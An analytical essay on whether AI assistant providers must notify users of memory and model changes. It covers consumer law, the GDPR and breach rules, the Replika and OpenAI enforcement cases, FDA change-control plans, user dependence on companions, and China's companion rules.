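| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | That the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | During use, with reminders at least every three hours for users it knows are minors |
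| New York's AI companion law | That the user is not talking to a human | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Public information about a very large model, such as its intended uses | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| California's automatic renewal law | A material change in the terms of a subscription, and how to cancel | When those terms change |

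None of these four laws expressly requires a provider to tell users that it has changed an assistant's memory. The omission is a little odd in New York, because the state's definition of an AI companion refers to a system that retains information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones. A companion app there must keep reminding users that it isn't human, but the law doesn't require it to tell them if it has lost their past conversations.

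SB 53 comes closest to a duty to announce changes, but the notice it requires is a public report about a model. An update as small as OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5 Instant may not be a substantial modification that requires a report, and a new memory system around the same model would not seem to be one.

The automatic renewal law requires a message to each affected subscriber, in a form they can keep. It mainly covers matters such as price, subscription length and how to cancel. A court might treat a large cut to an advertised memory feature as a change in the terms, but that would be a broad reading of the law, and it probably wouldn't help people with free accounts.

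Other states may go further, since chatbot bills have become common. For now, state laws against unfair and deceptive practices may be more useful to users. These laws were general enough to cover Apple's slowing of iPhones, and some let consumers sue companies directly.

If a state did want to require notice of memory changes, the FTC's July proposal would probably not be much of an obstacle. The proposal concerns companies that alter an assistant's answers to comply with state law. A provider would not have to alter any of its assistant's answers to tell the vegetarian that it had deleted her diet from memory.

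## Data protection and changes to remembered information

American deception law mostly depends on what a provider has told its customers about memory. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people whatever the company has promised, and the UK kept a very similar law when it left the EU. But the GDPR mainly protects people from companies that know too much about them, so it applies awkwardly to an assistant that forgets.

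### Why a remembered diet is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A ChatGPT memory such as "The user is vegetarian" qualifies because OpenAI stores it under the user's account, even if the entry doesn't include her name. Inferences also count, so the entry is personal data whether she stated her diet or ChatGPT inferred it from the recipes she asked for.

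Dash and colleagues used a model to look for GDPR-defined personal data in 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found it in 28% of them. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably far higher, since almost any entry about a user relates to her. The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and an entry about a user's fear of failure, for example, would be personal data too.

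Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include health and religious or philosophical beliefs. The researchers' model found such data in 7% of the entries, though 54% of the participants had at least one such entry. These figures are rough, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. An entry saying that a user is vegetarian might not count as special category data, but it almost certainly would if a background rewrite changed it to "vegetarian for religious reasons".

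### What regulators expect when a company changes its practices

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to handle personal data transparently. Under Article 13, a company that collects data from someone must tell that person, among other things, why it wants the data and how long it will keep it. Article 14 sets similar rules for data from other sources, and Article 12 requires companies to give all this information in plain language.

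The GDPR doesn't specify how to announce later changes to this information. WP29, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, addressed the question in guidelines known as WP260. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators cite them in their decisions.

WP29 wanted companies to tell people about any material change to a privacy notice. To judge whether a change is material, a company should consider how it affects people and how much it would surprise them. Spelling corrections are not material, but some changes always are, including a new purpose for the data and a new way for people to use their rights.

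WP29 assumed that most users only glance at messages about changes, so in its guidelines it asked for an email, letter or pop-up devoted to the change, with no marketing. It said that telling people to check the privacy notice regularly is insufficient and unfair. If a change could affect people, the company should announce it well in advance and explain the likely impact.

These expectations apply to changes in how a company handles data, not to changes in the data itself. For example, a provider that begins erasing memories after six months changes the storage period in its privacy notice. The provider should email users beforehand, because the change would surprise many of them. But when ChatGPT's background process removes the memory of the vegetarian's diet, nothing in OpenAI's privacy notice changes. EU consumer law probably makes much the same distinction.

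It is less clear whether a new memory system requires a change to the privacy notice. WP29 said that a company planning to infer things about people must tell them why, and what categories of information it will infer. A provider therefore has a new category to disclose if its old system saved only facts users stated and the new one also guesses their moods. The notice may need no change if the new system does the same job more accurately.

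### Using old chats for a new purpose

Article 13(3) sets a firmer deadline, requiring a company to tell people before it uses their personal data for a purpose other than the one it collected the data for. If a provider had collected information about the vegetarian's diet to personalise her recipes and now wanted to use it to select advertisements, it would have to tell her first. Telling her might not be enough, because the GDPR also bans new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose.

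In 2025, ChatGPT began using all of a user's past chats. Whether this was a new purpose depends, much as in American law, on what OpenAI had said the chats were for. A regulator could argue that someone who asked about a rash in 2023 didn't expect the question to affect replies two years later. WP29 linked the rule to what people could reasonably expect when they gave the company their data, which supports that argument. Neither Article 13(3) nor the Gateway case helps a user whose assistant forgets.

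### The Replika decision

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has enforced some of these duties against Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of data, had published an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of checking users' ages.

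Garante Privacy's findings on Luka's privacy policy, as it stood on 2 February 2023, matter most for memory. Luka offered the app in Italy but had published the policy only in English. The policy didn't distinguish between using data to run the chatbot and using it to develop the underlying model, and it gave no storage period or criteria for setting one. Luka revised the policy in February 2024 but still left out the storage period.

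The Garante didn't accuse Luka of changing anything without notice. But its reasoning means in practice that a provider that must state how long it keeps a user's memories can't quietly change that period without making the statement false. The Garante also quoted WP29's view that transparency duties apply again when a company makes material changes to its processing.

Luka didn't respond to the formal charges during the investigation but later challenged the decision in court. The announcement of the fine, Garante Privacy's *AI*, includes a note that an appeal is pending.

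### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's data-protection law resembles the GDPR, and the country's regulator, the ANPD, has acted against a company that announced a change poorly. Meta's new privacy policy, which took effect on 26 June 2024, let it train generative AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend that use of Brazilians' data and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply.

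In its preliminary assessment, the ANPD doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis, found that Meta had not explained the change clearly, and thought the company had made it too hard for people to object. It was also worried about children's data. Meta then agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form, and exclude data from under-18s for the time being. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August.

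This is the closest of these cases to a ruling on silent changes, because poor notice was one reason for the order and better notice was part of the remedy. It would be a useful precedent in Brazil if a provider began using people's old chats in a new way. But the order was provisional, and it concerned a new use of data on a huge scale. If an assistant stopped remembering someone's diet, only the ANPD's objection about unclear information might apply.

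### Accuracy and access

Companies must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This rule supports many of the edits that memory systems make, such as the update to the Singapore trip. It also prohibits changing "vegetarian" to "prefers vegetarian food" if that is wrong. The vegetarian user could demand a correction, but the accuracy rule doesn't require OpenAI to tell her about the edit.

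If the entry is gone, what remains may be accurate but incomplete. Article 16 gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, taking into account what the company uses it for. But she would have to notice the gap first, and then it would be quicker to tell ChatGPT again. OpenAI could also point out that the GDPR requires companies to hold no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which arguably encourages discarding old details.

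The right of access is more useful. Article 15 lets anyone ask a company for a copy of their personal data, including data that a memory page doesn't show, and the company normally has a month to respond. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to get their ChatGPT records.

A copy of a user's data shows only what the company holds at the time. A user who requested her data every few months could compare the copies to find what had disappeared. Few people would do this for minor information such as dinner plans, but a researcher could organise it for a group of volunteers.

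### The credit check that didn't match its explanation

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much people can learn about an automated decision. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

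In that case, C-203/22, the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because most people couldn't follow them. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the secret to a regulator or court, which decides what the person can see, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. The Court imposed no penalty because its task was to interpret the GDPR for the Vienna court that had referred the case.

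The right to an explanation covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not cover a dinner plan. The ruling might help someone if her bank used an assistant to refuse loans automatically and the income the assistant remembered for her had changed between two applications. Even then, she would get an explanation only if she asked for one after the refusal.

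The Court repeated that the right of access must let people check that their data is correct and that the company is using it lawfully, so that they can ask for corrections or deletion. That purpose applies beyond this case, and a provider would defeat it by answering an access request with a summary while its assistant drew on a fuller record.

### When a lost memory is a data breach

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, data breaches include leaks and also breaches of security that lead to the accidental destruction, loss or alteration of personal data. EDPB (2025), a summary by the European Data Protection Board, calls the loss or destruction of data an availability breach and its alteration an integrity breach. If a bug wipes an assistant's memories of its users, the provider may have a data breach even though nobody has seen data they shouldn't.

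When a bug in a memory feature erases stored data, a provider has a weak case for calling it a quality problem rather than a breach of security. The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification include incidents that arise inside a company, and their examples of lost availability include accidental deletion and a power failure. Even a temporary loss counts as a breach, unless it results from planned maintenance.

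The objection is much stronger when a background process removes the vegetarian's diet from memory. The software is working as OpenAI designed it, so there is no accident and no security failure. If a search misses her entry, there is probably no breach either, because the data is still intact and available.

The provider's duties depend on the risk to the people affected:

- It must record every breach, including a temporary one.
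- It must report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It should do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible.
- It must tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

The EDPB illustrates the second duty with two temporary losses of access to data. If a hospital can't open patients' critical medical records, it may have to cancel operations, which could put people at risk. If a media company can't send its newsletter for several hours, there is probably no risk to people.

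Most memory losses are closer to the newsletter example. If ChatGPT forgets that someone likes short emails, she can repeat the preference in a few seconds. Backups also reduce the risk. The law firm Wyrick's *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* describes a hypothetical case in which criminals locked a company's data and the company restored it from a backup within hours. The EDPB concluded that the company didn't have to report the attack to the regulator.

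Losing a record of a food allergy or a list of medicines is more serious. If the provider can't restore the entries, it would be hard to argue that the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the provider should report it to the regulator.

The threshold for telling users is higher. According to the JD Supra version of the law firm's article, every example in which the EDPB required a company to tell the people affected also involved a risk of identity theft. Erasing a memory doesn't help anyone steal an identity. The user also knows her own diet, so she still has the information the provider lost. The EDPB sees the higher threshold as a way to protect people from too many notices.

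Many of the examples involve identity theft, but it is not a legal condition. In one passage on encrypted data, the EDPB writes that people would have to be told if a loss could harm them and the company had no adequate backup. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, it writes only that such a loss "may require notification". The GDPR's own test is whether the risk is high, so a provider that permanently lost records of thousands of users' allergies should probably tell them, but one that lost their favourite colours would not need to.

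| What happens | Is it a breach? | Report to the regulator? | Tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A background rewrite drops a diet, as designed | Probably not | No | No |
| A fault hides all memories for three hours, then the provider restores them | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A bug permanently erases writing preferences | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A bug permanently erases allergies and medicines | Yes | Yes | Probably, if users rely on them |
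| A bug shows some users other people's health memories | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The fault that hid ChatGPT memories in November 2025 looks like an availability breach, so OpenAI would have had to record it. Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI also reported it to them.

When a provider has to tell users, the message must describe what happened, the likely consequences and what the provider is doing about it. The EDPB wants a separate message sent directly to each person. A press release or company blog post would not be enough by itself, and presumably neither would a status page. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the provider can instead make an equally effective public announcement.

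The GDPR also requires companies to have measures to quickly find out whether a breach has occurred. A provider can therefore be penalized for failing to notice that memories are disappearing, as well as for not reporting the loss once it knows.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

A familiar kind of data breach led to the best-known European case about ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards.

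Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In April it offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions. One condition was to show its privacy information to everyone in Italy, including existing users the next time they logged in. OpenAI responded with a window that linked to its privacy policy and help pages. This shows that a regulator can require OpenAI to show users a message inside ChatGPT, and that OpenAI can do so within weeks.

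Another condition was a tool for correcting false information about people in ChatGPT's answers, or for deleting their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching how to make corrections, and offered an email address and a form in the meantime.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had:

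- failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante
- not shown that it had chosen a legal basis for training its models before it began
- given people inadequate privacy information
- launched without a system for checking users' ages
- not carried out an earlier information campaign as ordered

A judge in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that recognition. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this argument and held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland while it was still open.

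The judge didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so the judgment neither confirms nor refutes the Garante's findings. There seems to be no report of a further appeal. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the Irish regulator can't punish that conduct, perhaps nobody can.

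Even if the fine had been upheld, it would have done little for a user whose assistant had lost a memory, because the breach was a leak and the complaint about privacy information concerned what OpenAI told people at the start. For memory changes today, the judgment matters mostly because it makes Ireland's regulator the one that would have to be persuaded to act.

### What remains after a user deletes a chat

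The vegetarian may also want ChatGPT to forget something. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may leave a separate saved memory in place, so she might wrongly assume that deleting the chat in which she mentioned a miscarriage removes the information. Other controls have similar gaps.

| What the user does in ChatGPT | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | A saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
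| Deletes a saved memory | The original remark in the chat, and a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | The chats and saved memories, and for up to 30 days what ChatGPT learned from past chats |
| Disconnects an app | Past conversations that used material from it |

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data, including derived data, erased in many circumstances. If a user wrote to OpenAI asking it to erase everything about her miscarriage, the company would normally have to find every copy itself.

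Clicking "delete" on one chat is more ambiguous. Some people delete chats to tidy their history and would be annoyed if the assistant then forgot their diet. Others want the information gone. A provider could ask, "Also delete what I remembered from this chat?" To do that, it would need a record of which chats each memory came from. Such a record is easy to keep for a single saved entry but harder for a summary that combines dozens of conversations, particularly if the same fact came up in several of them.

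A provider can also change what the delete button does. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's current memory system, deleting a chat stopped removing what Claude had learned from it. Deletion is one way for people to use their GDPR rights, so by WP29's standard Anthropic should have told European users about this change by email or pop-up, in addition to the blog post and help pages.

The 30-day periods may help explain why ChatGPT still produced some deleted details after 48 hours in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. Companies normally have a month to act on an erasure request, so the result doesn't prove a violation of Article 17. But OpenAI says it keeps logs of deleted memories for safety and debugging, and if the details came from those logs, the company was also using them for another purpose. The details could also have come from a copy that OpenAI's systems had not yet updated.

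### The court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, but for several months in 2025 it had to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete.

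The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and many developers, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI explained this in a blog post on 5 June, 23 days after the order. It said that it was storing the chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them. A deleted chat therefore shouldn't have influenced anyone's replies. The assistant behaved as before, even though users were wrong to think the delete button still erased their chats.

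Two users tried to object. Judge Wang turned down the first because the request came from a company without a lawyer. The second, Aidan Hunt, had learned of the order from an online forum. He argued that the order amounted to a mass surveillance programme and that users had received no warning. The judge rejected the comparison because a private company was keeping the data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit, and held that his privacy arguments didn't belong in a copyright case. OpenAI also objected, and lost before a district judge later in June.

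OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order.

OpenAI fought the order in court, so it would be unfair to blame the company for it, but nothing seems to have stopped OpenAI from telling users sooner. The order changed how long OpenAI kept deleted chats, so by WP29's standard Europeans had a good case that the company should have emailed them in May. An email couldn't have restored their ability to delete chats, but it would have let them decide what to type while the order lasted.

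## Which changes should require notice

A requirement to notify users needs a rule for which changes it covers, and there are four main candidates. Many users would have wanted to hear about the order to keep deleted chats, even though it had no effect on ChatGPT's replies. When ChatGPT rewrites a memory of a finished Singapore trip in the past tense, the edit affects later replies, but hardly anyone would want a message about it.

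| Rule | What the provider must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Tell users about each change to memory or other conditioning | Far too many messages |
| Material changes | Tell users about changes large enough to affect what a reasonable user would decide or rely on | Somebody has to judge what is material |
| Harmful changes only | Tell users when a change makes the assistant worse for them | The provider may not know about the harm, or may not admit it |
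| Published limits | State in advance what it may change and how far, and tell users if a change goes further | A provider can set the limits so wide that nothing exceeds them |

### Who has argued for what

Most scholars who have written about this prefer some version of the material-change rule. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose thresholds, because telling users about every change would overload them and telling them nothing would leave them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. In their simplest illustration, a system falls into one of three levels of accuracy, with boundaries at 68% and 90%. A diagnostic system whose accuracy drops from 97% to 91% stays in the top level, so nobody has to reassess it, but a doctor who relied on the old figure should probably be told. They therefore want a separate test for when to tell users. They are mainly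 concerned with high-risk systems, such as those in medicine.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI that government agencies use. An agency would have to announce a material change to its model and explain the expected impact. The paper argues that requiring full legal procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, consider "material change" too vague to enforce. They would replace it with three triggers:

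- If a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous new ability, the provider must evaluate it again in full.
- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far, the provider must update its documentation.
- If the provider modifies a component around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the search system or the computing budget, it must log the change within a fixed time.

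The component trigger is close to the every-change rule because it applies however small the effect is. It would have required Anthropic to log two of its three Claude Code changes in the spring of 2026: the lower effort setting, which is a computing budget, and the length limit, which was in the system prompt. The third change, the pruning, doesn't clearly fit any component on the list. The process that writes memories doesn't clearly fit either, although a change to how an assistant searches them would count.

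Abraham and Bucknall also scored nine providers on what they disclose. Eight published release notes, but these covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version of the model it used. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

Providers have promised little that a customer could enforce. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it withdraws a model, but the promise is in its documentation, which it can rewrite at any time. In 2025 OpenAI promised to communicate even subtle updates to its models, which amounts to giving notice of every change, but it has only partly kept that promise.

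Euroconsumers has campaigned against updates that make products worse, and German consumer organisations took Amazon to court over its advertising email, but neither effort concerned an assistant's memory. Xu and colleagues come closest by proposing that providers make material changes to their memory rules visible. None of these efforts deals with an automatic edit to what an assistant remembers about one person, so applying them to the vegetarian whose diet was lost from memory takes some guesswork.

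### How a change-control plan works

The idea of publishing limits in advance comes from medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, because manufacturers may want to retrain a model many times. Since a law of December 2022, they have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan cover:

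- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- the likely impact of those changes

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above set levels, so the manufacturer can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and no less accurate. But the manufacturer has to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't mention doses.

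Manufacturers still need to inform users about changes made under an authorised plan. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan, describe each change the manufacturer has made under it, and explain how users will hear about changes, for example through a version history. The FDA can also require a plan to include notification if the device stops working as intended.

Plans are optional and still fairly rare. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%. The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems that keep learning. As *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) explains, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The arrangement wouldn't apply to the vegetarian's assistant,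 because a dinner planner isn't a high-risk system.

A provider could write a similar plan for memory. It might read:

- The background process may update dates, merge duplicates, and drop details that a user mentioned once and hasn't needed for a year.
- It will not drop a diet, an allergy, a medicine or anything the user asked it to remember without telling her.
- A new memory system must keep at least 98% of the entries that the old one kept in tests.

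Under this plan, the vegetarian would know that her diet was protected, and the provider would owe her a message only if it broke the rule. The percentage protects her much less. If a million users have 32 entries each, a provider could stay within the limit and still lose 640,000 entries:

1,000,000 × 32 × 0.02 = 640,000

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for building assistants and companions. They found that whether a limit held depended on whether code enforced it or a prompt only told the model to respect it. If the plan relies on a prompt that says "never drop an allergy", the background process may sometimes drop one. A program that compares the protected entries before and after each rewrite would be safer.

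The larger difficulty is that no regulator reviews an assistant's memory in advance, so the provider would set its own limits. It could say only that memories may change over time, as OpenAI's help page already does. A published limit is useful only if it is specific enough for someone to show that the provider has exceeded it.

### What makes a change material

Providers can start with how a change affects replies, but the average effect can hide rare, dangerous errors. Suppose one update removes the bullet points from every reply, and another puts gluten into one recipe in a thousand for people who can't eat it. Abraham and Bucknall's drift test would easily catch the first and probably miss the second, which is far more dangerous. They also warn that providers could tune a product to do well on the test prompts while its behaviour drifted on others. Ferrario and Hatherley treat materiality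 as depending on who is using the system and for what. A provider can't know every user's circumstances, but it can work out which kinds of memory entries are dangerous to lose.

Users should also be told about changes that are hard to discover, and told in advance about changes that are hard to reverse. If the assistant loses a user's preference for bullet points, she will see the difference immediately and can ask for them back. If it loses the record of her diet, the change is hard to see, and a button that restores the record won't help her until she knows it has gone. If a change is permanent, she needs to hear about it beforehand, while she can still copy her data.

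Hidden changes can confuse users of companion apps. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a user who asks, "Was the filter reinforced this month?" Several others wrote that they didn't understand the updates or the moderation rules.

The provider's promises should also count. If it advertises an assistant that remembers allergies, a user has good reason to stop mentioning hers, and a change that breaks the promise is material even if it affects few replies. But the absence of a promise should not reduce the notice required, because that would give providers an incentive to promise nothing.

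### How far people depend on an assistant

Some people would lose much more than a convenient recipe. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users everywhere without telling them. When users flirted with their companions, the companions now replied that they wanted to change the subject. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

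De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika forums from that January and February. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because the forums became much busier, but the negative share of posts increased by about 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022, that share had fallen by about one point. Moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

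The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things they often interacted with and to rate how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite brand (47).

People who post in Replika forums are probably more attached to the app than most users. The study also can't separate the effect of the removal from the effect of not announcing it. Users had lost something they valued, and many would have been just as upset with a month's warning.

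The withdrawal of GPT-4o allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice. OpenAI first removed it without warning in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, the company brought the model back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work had been a mistake. OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out 15 days later.

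*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the second withdrawal, the one OpenAI had announced in advance. Notice didn't persuade these users to accept the change, and it may have given them time to organise. It also gave them time to move their work to another model, but a count of posts can't measure that benefit.

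About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could have up to two.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style or the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support or a shared history | 11% |

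The last category, the closest to memory, was the least common of the six. Most of these users seem to have cared more about how the model behaved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the first withdrawal, quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user would have felt that Rui was gone even if his memories had survived the change of model.

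Wu used a language model to classify the posts, so the percentages are approximate. The accounts averaged about ten posts each and were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The study shows what committed users cared about, but not how common such attachment is. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that no earlier published study had tested users' claims that GPT-4o's successors were colder.

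Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that people deserve at least several months' warning before a provider withdraws a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The evidence on dependence supports something like this. A message on the day of the change would have told Replika's users why their companions were rejecting them, but it wouldn't have given them time to prepare or a way to keep their companions as they were. When people depend heavily on a product, they need early notice and, if possible, an option to stay with the old version.

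### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would say that a person can depend on a record so closely that it becomes part of her mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because he uses his notebook as she uses her memory.

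"The Extended Mind" treats Otto's notebook as part of his memory, but not every notebook would qualify. Otto always has his with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts what he reads there. The paper also suggests, with less confidence, that he must have consciously accepted the information at some point.

"The Extended Mind," a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on his notebook for a museum's address. The paper adds that interfering with such an object could be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, anyone who secretly rewrote the address would be changing what Otto believes. If an assistant's memory can play the same part in a user's life, a provider that silently edits it is altering that user's mind. The user would then have a strong claim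 to be told, and probably to be asked first.

The objection is that most assistant memory is nothing like Otto's notebook. The vegetarian knows what she eats without asking ChatGPT. The software looks things up in the memory for her, and she may not be able to see all of it. She probably never approved it, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had initiated 96% of the entries in their sample. A summary that a background process rewrites is more like someone else's notes about her.

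A saved entry can be much closer to Otto's notebook. Suppose a man with a failing memory stores a list of his medicines and asks the assistant every morning which tablets to take. He wrote the list, always has it with him, and trusts it. A silent edit could be about as serious for him as a false page in the notebook would be for Otto.

Even then, calling the list part of his mind may not add much. Inga's memories fade and shift without notice, so being part of a mind can't by itself create a right to be told. The edit to the medicine list is objectionable because somebody else made it and he could be hurt. A pharmacist who secretly altered his pill chart would wrong him in the same way, whether or not the chart was part of his mind. The argument is more useful for identifying the entries that deserve the most protection, which are those a user wrote or approved and regularly relies on.

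### China's rules for companions

China's rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer such interaction. The rules would therefore not cover an ordinary dinner planner.

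Article 20 of City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules, requires a provider to tell users before it stops offering a service, or to publish an announcement promptly if it can't tell them in advance. When new technology significantly changes a service, Article 22 instead requires the provider to carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator. The provider must do the same when it launches a service, adds a related function, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

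No article requires the provider to tell users about a major change. The regulator can examine matters that few users could judge, such as training data and the handling of emergencies. But the list of what an assessment must cover doesn't specifically mention whether companions will keep their memories or character.

Replika's 2023 update might have fallen outside both articles. The company kept the service running, so Article 20 wouldn't have applied. The company also removed a function instead of adding one or adopting new technology. If it had acted because of a major safety risk, Article 24 would have required it to restrict the service and keep records, but not to explain the restriction to users.

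Where no other law sets a penalty, the fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if people's lives or health suffer. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would be a much greater threat to a large company. China's approach resembles the FDA's in that experts assess changes for safety, but the FDA also recommends telling users what has changed.

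### Reasons for silence

Providers have some good reasons not to announce a change when they make it, but in most cases they could still announce it later or describe it in more general terms.

**Security fixes.** Google may withhold the details of a Chrome flaw until most users have the fix, and an assistant's provider could reasonably do the same. This concern justifies only a delay in notice. If attackers had used the flaw to plant false memories, the affected users would need to know in order to remove them.

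**Users in crisis.** ChatGPT may switch models or draw on a safety summary when a user seems suicidal. A banner announcing this could humiliate the user, interrupt a conversation that was helping, or be seen by someone else. A message the next week could bring back the distress. General notice works better here. The provider can publish that it does this, what triggers it and how long it keeps any notes. But general notice doesn't help users whose summaries are wrong, because they can't correct notes they don't know about. A settings page where users could look up their own summaries would help them without sending a message to anyone who didn't want one.

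Providers often run short experiments that test a new version on some of their users, and telling people which version they have can distort the result. Pareek and colleagues found that news of a model update raised people's trust in an AI even though the AI was no more accurate. Providers could avoid this problem by saying in general terms that the product runs experiments, then summarizing each one when it ends.

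Notifying users after an experiment isn't enough if it can harm them before then. A test that drops food allergies from memory could make someone ill on the first day, so the provider should rule out such tests in advance. Unrecorded experiments can also hinder the provider's own debugging. Anthropic reports that an internal test of how Claude Code queued messages was one reason its engineers had trouble reproducing the pruning bug.

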